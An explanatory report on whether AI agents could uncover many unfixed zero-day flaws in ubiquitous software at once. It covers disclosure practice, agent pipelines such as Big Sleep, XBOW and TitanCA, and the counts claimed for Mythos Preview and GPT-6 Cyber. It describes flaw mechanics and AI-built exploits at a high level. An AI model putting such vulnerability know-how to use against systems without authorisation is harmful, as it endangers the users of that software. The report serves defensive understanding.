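# Whether AI Could Find Many Zero-Day Flaws in Widely Used Software at Once

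## What is a zero-day, and what would it mean to have many at once?

A zero-day is a software security flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw. For decades, finding one in well-tested software was slow work for specialists. AI systems can now search code for such flaws, including code that runs almost everywhere. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws that affected every PHP installation that serves web requests, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Whether AI could leave many such flaws open at once depends on separate facts about software, attackers and repairs, which the field's terms often do not distinguish.

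### One flaw, from discovery to the last update

To keep the terms apart, suppose that a small volunteer team maintains a database engine called Tallybook. Other programmers build it into products that need to store records, so copies of it are in a messaging app, a web browser, a hospital's booking system and a home router. Eleven years ago a contributor wrote the function that reads a record from a file. Each record begins with a number giving its length, and the function copies that many bytes into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that they fit. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but if the number is too large, the function writes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it.

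The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone break its security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of flaws, require a vulnerability to have a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means that someone can read or change information they should not, or stop the system from working, so a bug that only puts a button in the wrong place does not count.

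On 2 March a researcher has an AI agent read Tallybook's code, and the agent flags the function. Fuzzing, the older method of feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes, had never triggered the fault. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) would call what she has so far a candidate report, meaning a suspicion that a flaw may exist. It becomes an accepted vulnerability once the maintainers or their security team confirm it, and an exploitable vulnerability once there is also a credible path of attack. Pesoli and colleagues criticize much public debate for calling all of these "bugs" and treating the counts as equivalent.

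The researcher builds a file that makes Tallybook crash, which shows that the flaw is real but not yet that an attacker could gain anything from it. An attacker would need an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. Here, the exploit would be a file whose surplus bytes change what the program does next. Defenders most fear remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network.

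The Tallybook flaw alone might be enough in the hospital's booking system, which accepts uploaded files and has few other defences. The browser is a hardened target, meaning its makers have built and tested it so that a single flaw rarely gives an attacker control. It handles web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that process still cannot open the user's files. They need a second flaw to get out of the sandbox and perhaps a third in the operating system. Exploits used in sequence like this make up an exploit chain. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of zero-day researchers, long defended publishing some unfixed flaws partly by arguing that one published flaw was typically one link of a chain, and the remaining links took substantial work.

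By the definition above, the flaw has been a zero-day for all of its eleven years, but usage varies. The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the reporting of flaws since 1988, gives three competing meanings for "zero-day vulnerability" in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, and three more each for "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack". Some depend on whether the software's maker knows about the flaw, others on whether the public does. A tally of zero-day vulnerabilities can include many flaws that nobody has used against a victim, which a tally of zero-day attacks would leave out.

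On 6 March the researcher writes privately to Tallybook's maintainers and gives them a deadline. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately and allows a fixed time, often 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. Deadlines were a response to earlier delays. For over a decade Project Zero's researchers had let makers set the date, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came.

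Waiting is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, point out that the whole practice presumes discovery to be scarce. When two parties find the same flaw independently, the field calls it rediscovery, and AI plausibly makes it more common, since a second model can read the same function. Two prominent finders shortened their deadlines in November 2026 for this reason among others:

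- Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and the period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).
- The AI company Anthropic went from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, as Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced. The change applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* adds that flaws already under attack keep a limit of seven days.

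A shorter disclosure deadline leaves less time for others to rediscover the flaw, but it also makes the vendor more likely to miss the deadline, in which case a secret zero-day becomes public before a patch exists.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw on a scale up to 10, based on its technical characteristics. Under version 3, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and a score from 9.0 to 10.0 is "critical", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database. The organisation behind CVSS has stressed that the score measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", as The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports. For example, a critical flaw endangers few people if the program has only forty users. A low score also doesn't prevent attackers from finding a flaw, as Project Zero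 notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

On 20 April the maintainers release a new version of Tallybook that checks the length. The flaw also receives a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, the number identifies the flaw, not the fix, and the record should appear within 72 hours of public disclosure. Secret zero-days therefore have no published record, so a count of CVE records covers only disclosed flaws and reveals little about how many people are keeping secret.

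From 20 April the Tallybook flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is public and the software's maker has fixed it, but every machine that hasn't been updated is still vulnerable. In some ways the danger is now greater, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, notice the added check and work out what it was for. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has shortened this work so much that zero time from patch to exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

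The delay between a fix coming out and a user installing it is called the "patch gap". A component like Tallybook also has an earlier delay, between its maintainers having a fix and the companies that build the component into their products adopting it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap". In the example, the browser's maker ships the new Tallybook within days and the browser updates itself. The messaging app follows in May. The hospital waits for its supplier, then for a weekend when it can restart the booking system, which in September becomes the last machine to get the update. The router's maker has gone out of business, so its routers stay vulnerable until their owners throw them away. CERT/CC calls this a "forever day" flaw, and also uses the term when a maker has retired a product or an owner never installs an available fix.

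This was a fairly lucky sequence. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes a flaw's history as six events: the maker learns of it, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public learns of it, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. Six events can come in 720 orders, but a maker must know of a flaw before fixing it, and a fix must exist before anyone can install it, which leaves 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* also assumes that a public exploit immediately informs the public and that public knowledge immediately informs the maker, which leaves 70. These range from orders in which the fix is in place before the public learns of the flaw to orders in which attacks come first and the maker learns of the flaw from an exploit already in circulation. The researcher's good conduct doesn't determine which order occurs, because someone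 else may have found the Tallybook flaw years before she did.

### Why one flaw exposes many organisations

The hospital, the browser's maker and the owners of the routers have no dealings with one another, but they are exposed to the same flaw because programmers assemble modern software largely from parts that other people wrote. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) says that even security-minded developers often build on components written with less care.

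Ubiquitous software is software or components present on a large share of the world's machines or in a large share of its organisations. The components that matter most are those that other software depends on. A database engine can be part of a product whose owner has never heard of it. Every website written in a given language depends on a language runtime, the program that executes code in that language. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* notes that WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento all run on PHP, so changing a site's own code cannot fix a flaw in PHP itself. Several browsers and many apps that display web content often share a browser engine, which turns the code of a web page into what the user sees.

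CVE records don't show this difference in reach. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one CVE number, so the Tallybook flaw counts once, just like a flaw in the program with forty users. But counting installed copies can overstate the danger. If the messaging app uses Tallybook only for files it has written itself, the app contains the flaw, but a stranger has no way to deliver the malicious file.

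A flaw is also harder to keep secret when many companies ship the affected software. For every company that ships Tallybook to have an update ready on the same day, someone has to tell them all beforehand. jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) argues that an embargo between two vendors will probably hold, but one among twenty is far more likely to break early, especially if one of them develops its code in public and posts the fix there.

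### Three meanings of "at once"

People who warn of AI finding many zero-days "at once" can mean that finders discover many in the same period, that many are known and unfixed at the same time, or that someone uses or publishes many at the same time.

The rate of discovery mostly determines how much work maintainers have, but the number of flaws open at once also depends on how long fixes take. On average, that number equals the flaws found per week multiplied by the weeks each one takes to fix. If finders report ten flaws a week in widely used software and each takes six weeks to fix, about sixty are open on any given day. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and halves the time to fix, the number stays at about sixty. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and maintainers fall behind, the number grows for as long as flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

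Those sixty form a batch, meaning a set of zero-days in ubiquitous software that are all unfixed at the same time. Who knows about them matters as much as how many there are. A stockpile is the set of zero-days that one party knows about and has not yet had fixed, whether by choice or because fixing takes time. An intelligence agency that keeps flaws for spying has a stockpile, and so does an AI company waiting for volunteers to answer its reports. Their intentions differ, but a thief who copied the company's list would have much the same thing as the agency. Sixty flaws known to one party are also more dangerous than sixty spread across thirty finders, because a single holder can choose among them and combine them into chains.

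The number of zero-days in a batch matters most to defenders because it measures their exposure before any fix can help. A catastrophe would require someone to use or publish many of them at once. An attacker who used them secretly would give defenders no warning, but would be the only one who had them. Publishing the flaws would alert defenders, but it would also let any attacker use them. This has happened on a small scale. Infosecurity Magazine reported that N-able, which makes a tool called N-central for managing other companies' computers, rushed out fixes after 33 zero-days went public.

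Sixty flaws on one day are worse than one a week for sixty weeks, partly because people lose their alternatives. CERT/CC recalls that its advice in 2004 to "use a different browser" was controversial, and asks how people would take "use a different phone" today. People can at least follow such advice when only one flaw is unpatched. If the other phone, the other browser and the servers behind them all have unpatched flaws on the same day, people have nothing to switch to, and the same few engineers have to repair everything.

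### What a dangerous batch requires

A batch that could do this kind of harm has to meet six conditions, and the questions that follow test them one by one.

1. The flaws exist. Widely used software must still contain many serious mistakes after years of human review and fuzzing.
2. AI finds them, and quickly enough that many are open together.
3. They are real. Maintainers or other experts must be able to confirm them, since a list of false alarms threatens only the maintainers' time.
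4. Attackers can exploit them, which on hardened targets means completing a chain.
5. They reach many machines. The software must be ubiquitous, and the flaw must lie where an attacker's input can get to it.
6. They stay secret or unfixed for long enough, so that a holder can gather a stockpile or attackers can act before updates arrive.

A flaw has to pass all of these tests, so the number of dangerous flaws can be far smaller than the number announced. Pesoli and colleagues write part of the calculation as N × s × e, where N is the number of candidate reports, s is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities, and e is the share of those that attackers could exploit. To use invented figures, if 60% of 1,000 candidates are genuine and 10% of those are exploitable, 60 exploitable vulnerabilities remain. If a fifth of these are in ubiquitous software and half of those are still unfixed on a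 given day, the batch contains six flaws.

Real shares can't be multiplied this simply. The most widely used software is often also the best defended, so a rate of exploitable flaws measured on obscure programs probably overstates the rate in browsers and phones. The time needed to fix a flaw also varies, even among widely used software. A browser company with its own security team may need days, while a volunteer project may need months.

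## How do AI agents find flaws that people and older tools missed?

To produce a batch of zero-days, AI must find real flaws quickly, including in code that specialists have already searched. The systems that do this are agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a code search, a debugger and a command line. An agent picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents on the Linux kernel, Apple's kernel, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications. The researchers used general-purpose models, not restricted ones such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The agents did best when the researchers split the work into stages. When they simply asked an agent to point out the vulnerabilities in a piece of firmware, its guesses were hard to confirm and often wrong.

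### From choosing a target to writing the report

A system that searches thousands of targets has to rank them, unlike someone who only wants to search Tallybook, the database engine in the earlier example. The company XBOW makes an AI tool that tests websites with their owners' permission. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company scored sites by signs such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and the underlying technology. The company also compared page text and screenshots to avoid testing many copies of the same site. The ranking wasn't perfect, and one programme whose rules banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

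The agent then reads the code to find where outside data enters and follows that data through the program. In Tallybook, it would go from the code that opens a file to the number giving a record's length, then to the function that copies the record. An agent doesn't always need the source code. For Windows drivers, Bajaj and colleagues used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something close to readable code. They also had the agents describe what a driver was for, and guess what might be wrong with it, before looking at how it worked. Agents that skipped this step tended to focus too much on suspicious patterns and ignore the driver's purpose.

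The result is a hypothesis, for example that a record whose length is too large will overwrite memory. Most false findings arise at this step. Most of the hypotheses about Windows drivers were wrong, sometimes because the agent had missed a check in another function.

To test a hypothesis, the agent writes an input or a small program that should trigger the flaw, and runs it. For memory errors, it can use a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. Some software is hard to run outside its own device. For the drivers, the researchers used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically whether any input could reach the suspect line and cause the fault. For the firmware, an agent reported blank encryption keys in the Bluetooth code as a vulnerability, then asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and recommended brands and models. The captured traffic showed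 that the device never used that code, and the agent withdrew the finding.

Separate checkers, which XBOW calls validators, keep the agent from judging its own work. To test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a site visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the code runs. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credits the tool's success to fixed, non-AI checks like this one, because a language model's claim that a flaw exists can't be trusted. Some of XBOW's validators do use a language model, according to the company's own post.

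A finding can pass its test and still be false, because the test doesn't show what the program was supposed to do. Bajaj and colleagues received more than 200 reports from agents on about 25 web applications. Each report included a demonstration that the agents had run on a local copy. A second round of agents, told to keep only flaws that a remote attacker could use, discarded half of the reports, but people who reviewed the rest still found many false ones. One report described a process that exposed passwords for cloud services, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's accounts could start it. Another warned that one user could see another's data, which the application's rules allowed.

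The remaining findings need sorting, because one mistake can cause crashes in several places and somebody may have reported it already. Agents can group crashes by cause and write the report, usually with a description, the affected lines, a demonstration and a proposed fix. Lbath and colleagues found that about 5% of the reports that curl, a widely used download tool, received in 2025 held up, compared with 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Better checking can't explain the whole difference, because the senders and the code also differed.

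Checking can't recover a flaw that the agent never noticed. In an experiment described in July by PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, one autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours and missed an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application. Repeating the search helps, because each run takes a different path through the code. PentesterLab (2026) reported in August that the security company Aikido had run ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

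### Why some flaws escape fuzzers

Fuzzers run code on many inputs without reading it for meaning. Most modern ones keep any altered input that reaches new code and alter it further. Fuzzers also need a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test, so code that no harness reaches goes untested. Unlike an agent's hypothesis, though, a crash is good evidence that something is wrong.

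Some flaws give a fuzzer no sign that it is getting close to triggering them. Bajaj and colleagues used an AI agent together with Google's fuzzer, syzkaller, to find such a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that combines several network connections into one. If one thread was sending a packet over each connection while another added a new connection, the first could use memory that it had already released. The flaw lasted from January 2022 to March 2026, although syzkaller was testing the kernel throughout. A fuzzer could run both pieces of code many times without hitting the rare timing that caused the fault, and near misses looked the same as any other run. The agent recognised that the two pieces of code were related and directed syzkaller to concentrate on them.

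One flaw in Apple's kernel was much easier to spot by reading the code than to trigger. A comment in the code said to reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the condition below it did the reverse. A fuzzer would have needed a harness that varied the size of the receiving buffers and the incoming network data together to trigger the flaw. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Another flaw in the same kernel had survived for more than a decade because it appeared only at a certain point in an exchange between two machines. Standard software for that protocol wasn't flexible enough to reach that point, so the agent wrote its own software for one side of the exchange.

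Logic errors are even harder for a fuzzer to find, because they don't crash the program. A website that doesn't check whether a user may open a file, for example, simply opens it. Bajaj and colleagues think agents are well suited to finding these errors, because an agent can work out a rule for the particular application and test whether the code breaks it. Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, is more doubtful. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), she says AI is less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business operates, as with a refund process that customers can abuse. Both views could be right if an agent's success depends on where the rule is written down. An agent can read a permission rule in the code, but it may have no way of knowing a refund policy that only the staff know.

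### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep began at Project Zero as Naptime, a framework for testing whether language models could do security research, and became a joint project with Google DeepMind. The team ran its first large real-world trial on SQLite, a widely used database engine similar in role to the fictional Tallybook. A contestant in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had found a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier in 2024.

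Google Project Zero (2024) used variant analysis, which starts from a known flaw or a recent change and looks for related mistakes nearby. The team gave the agent recent code changes and their descriptions and asked whether similar problems remained, rather than asking it to search all of SQLite.

In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now long out of date. It began with a vague hypothesis about how SQLite planned certain queries. Its first test failed because it needed an extension missing from that copy of the program. The agent then looked for a built-in feature that would run the same code and wrote a new query, which crashed the program. SQLite uses the column number −1 to mean a row's own identifier, but one function treated it as an ordinary position in a list and wrote to memory before the start of the list. The flaw was only loosely related to the change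 that the agent had started from. The agent's explanation became much more precise after the crash, which is another reason to run tests and not rely on the first hypothesis.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, in October 2024, before it reached an official release. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had missed it because its harness left out the relevant extension, and another harness contained an older version of the function. The Big Sleep team then tried to find the flaw with a fuzzer and failed after 150 CPU-hours, even with the right keywords in the starting inputs. The comparison was not ideal because that fuzzer copes badly with database queries, most of which become invalid when altered. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

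In July, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was critical, "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being used. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was, a spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. They passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025) writes in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that a person would have had to search two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack might be close.

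Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders can't check that nobody else knew of the flaw or that an attack was imminent. The clues also made Big Sleep's search much narrower. But if Google's account is right, an attacker lost the use of a zero-day in very widely used software because a defender could search for it quickly.

By October 2026, Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws and developers had fixed 82 (94%), according to Lbath and colleagues, who class it among programmes that send outside maintainers selected reports rather than bulk ones. The high share of fixes suggests that the reports were sound and that maintainers could keep up, but it doesn't show how many hypotheses the agent or its operators discarded.

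### What a leaderboard rank measures

Other agents have become known through bug bounty platforms, where organisations invite outsiders to test their systems and often pay for valid reports. One of them, XBOW, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in mid-2025 after sending about 1,060 reports. Its staff reviewed each report before it was sent, to comply with HackerOne's rules, so the results reflect some human screening.

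Lbath and colleagues calculate that programmes judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine. The organisations had resolved 130 of the reports, accepted 303 but mostly not fixed them, and classed 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. The 72% includes the duplicates, which were real flaws that someone else had reported first. The resolved and accepted reports alone make up 49% of the total. XBOW's post also states that programme owners confirmed every submission, which the 245 informative and inapplicable reports contradict. Of the reports from the previous 90 days that owners had rated, about two thirds were of medium or low severity.

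HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins explained in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) that the leaderboard ranks participants by reputation, which depends on how many flaws they find and how important each one is. A high rank is good evidence that an AI agent can find many real flaws in live systems without seeing their source code. But it doesn't show what share of flaws the agent misses, and a tester with a low success rate can still rank highly. For example, according to FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), an agent that sent 150 reports from April to June placed third on the US board. Organisations accepted 19 of the reports, and another 58 were duplicates.

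Rank is even weaker evidence that AI could find a batch of zero-days in widely used software, because the targets are mostly websites and other systems that each belong to one organisation. A flaw in an airline's booking page, unlike one in a shared component, exists in one place and is gone once the airline fixes it. XBOW did find one flaw with wider reach. It was in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software, and affected more than 2,000 hosts.

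*XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that by August 2025 XBOW had also reached first place on the global leaderboards and was turning to testing customers' software before release. Shinobi, another AI tester, topped a HackerOne business leaderboard in August 2026. Its makers had almost decided not to compete because they assumed that earlier AI products had already found the easy bugs. Sprague expects routine medium-severity flaws to earn less as AI makes them easier to find. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

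In October 2026, Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai had won a three-month HackerOne ranking with open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. A Korean report by SBS, *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*, identified the model as GLM 5.2 and the ranking as the one for the third quarter. Anyone can download such a model and run it without supervision, so its maker can't cut off a user who attacks systems without permission. Tenzai's own engineering still mattered. The July PentesterLab article argues that most of the work of building a useful agent is outside the model, in choosing targets, logging in to them and checking findings.

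Tenzai targeted organisations' live networks, but open-weight models have also found flaws in widely used software. Lbath and colleagues report that in April 2026 Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities found by an agent running on Kimi K2.5, another Chinese open-weight model. In October, researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro inside a published framework on a company's production code, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

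### TitanCA, a pipeline for shared code

TitanCA applies the same division between finding and checking to open-source code on a large scale. Singapore Management University and the country's Government Technology Agency built it to examine code as programmers submit it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four modules:

- The Matcher compares each function with a database of known vulnerable ones, and a language model judges whether a resemblance is real. A match counts as a finding and skips the remaining modules.
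- The Filter examines functions that matched nothing. The researchers trained it on pairs of sound and misleading explanations of the same code, and it discards functions that it classes as safe.
- The Inspector holds a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as the code's author, a third summarises the dispute and a fourth gives the verdict.
- The Adapter retrains the models on false alarms from one organisation's own code. The open-source search leaves it out.

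The Filter raises too many false alarms to work alone. In tests, it caught about 77% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,100 functions are vulnerable. The Filter would flag 77 of those and 200 safe functions, so only about 28% of its alarms would be right. Vulnerable functions are probably rarer than that in most real code, which would make the percentage even lower. The team's earliest version, a single model trained to do the whole job, produced too many false alarms to manage. A later version ran the Filter and the Inspector side by side, which wasted money because every trial takes several calls to a language model. Running the cheaper Filter first cut the cost substantially.

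The team chose to miss some flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers who receive too many stop reading them. It measures performance with a score called F0.3, which combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are real, with recall (R), the share of real flaws caught:

F0.3 = (1 + 0.3²) × P × R / (0.3² × P + R)

A tool with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.84, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.52. The more common F1 score uses 1 instead of 0.3 and gives both tools 0.64. An attacker might prefer the second tool, since its false alarms would take time to test but wouldn't bother any maintainers.

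By March 2026 TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 zero-days, which the developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 had received CVE records. About 35% of the flaws were critical, and 91% had low attack complexity, meaning they would be fairly easy to exploit once someone knew about them. The total is weaker evidence about widely used software, because a collection that large must include many repositories that few people use. Zhang and colleagues also don't count the reports that developers rejected, so the pipeline's precision in practice is unclear.

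This version of TitanCA examined one function at a time. It could plausibly have caught Tallybook's missing length check, which sits in a single function, but the Linux flaw depended on two functions running at the same moment. In March 2026 the team began a second phase that lets the agents look beyond individual functions.

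## How many real flaws has AI found in widely used software?

TitanCA searched a huge collection of code, much of it probably little used. The largest counts in important software come from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because the company lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. Instead, it let selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to search their own code and open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days by the announcement, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

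### Thousands of findings from Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

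The oldest flaw in their account had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It involved TCP, the protocol that delivers internet data complete and in order. A receiving computer can tell the sender which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. A start far enough outside the expected range made the arithmetic overflow, so OpenBSD treated the same number as both before a gap and after all the data received so far. It then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. A stranger could crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, which is serious for a firewall but much less severe than remote code execution. This was the worst flaw found in about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000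 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The second well-known example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which encodes and decodes video for many other programs. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice each part of the picture belonged to. In that table, 65,535 meant "no slice". Ordinary video uses a handful of slices, but a frame with 65,536 of them made FFmpeg mistake an empty position for a real one and write outside its memory. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without triggering the fault, according to Anthropic's announcement. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

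Outsiders could check very little else in April. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the findings, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to protect users. For some of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

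Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave better evidence. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) that they rated high or critical.

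Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate assumes that the assessed findings were typical. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so a smaller share of the remaining findings may be confirmed. Neither percentage covers the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

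The model's severity ratings also looked less reliable in May than in April. Reviewers agreed with the exact rating in 89% of the first 198 reports. In the larger group, they rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 31%, below "high".

Some of the confirmed flaws were in very widely used software, such as wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The wolfSSL flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine to a visitor. That flaw now has a fix, but many others did not when Anthropic published its update. The company had told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which they had fixed 75, and it had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. One company therefore knew of roughly 1,280 serious unfixed flaws in open-source software at the same time. Anthropic may have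 missed some fixes, and only the model had judged the severity of some of the flaws. Even so, this was the kind of batch that people worry about, although Anthropic was trying to get the flaws fixed.

The update's biggest number deserves less weight because it came with no overall confirmation rate. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, accounted for 400 of these, among 2,000 bugs of all kinds. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called something about the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. His objection is strongest against the partners' totals, because the 1,752 assessments had a stated denominator and outside reviewers, though Anthropic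 works with the reviewing firms and published the results itself.

### Three searches of Firefox

Firefox allows a better check because its maker, Mozilla, has published its own accounts. At least three AI models also searched the browser within a year.

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which Anthropic compares to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* adds that the model found 90 other bugs. Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs they sent, which matches the total of 22 and 90. Only about one in five of those bugs was a vulnerability.

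In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found (Mozilla, *The zero-days are numbered*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary browsing could trigger a high-severity flaw, while a moderate one requires the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit before rating a flaw. If a crash shows signs of a dangerous memory error, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. Most high-severity flaws would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox.

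Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times what Opus 4.6 found, but Mozilla had also changed its methods. After receiving the first reports, it built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Many agents search separate files, and further steps remove duplicates and track fixes. This system was already finding serious flaws with Opus 4.6 before Mozilla tried Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both better models and better methods of using them.

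The 271 were among 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Of the rest, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. AI therefore found about 345 of the 423, not counting any that the outside reporters found with it. No human team could have matched that speed, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's remark that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs it had seen.

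In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and test vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 more Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more severe than previously thought, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found previously unknown high-severity flaws after several generations of other models had searched the code. His statement gives no number, so the figure of 81 is OpenAI's.

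The three totals don't show which model is best at finding flaws. The 22 and the 271 include flaws of every severity, while the 81 are all rated high-severity. Counting only high-severity flaws, the totals are 14, 180 and 81. GPT-6 Cyber also had a harder target, because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws found in the earlier searches.

OpenAI's largest count of flaws comes from the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown.

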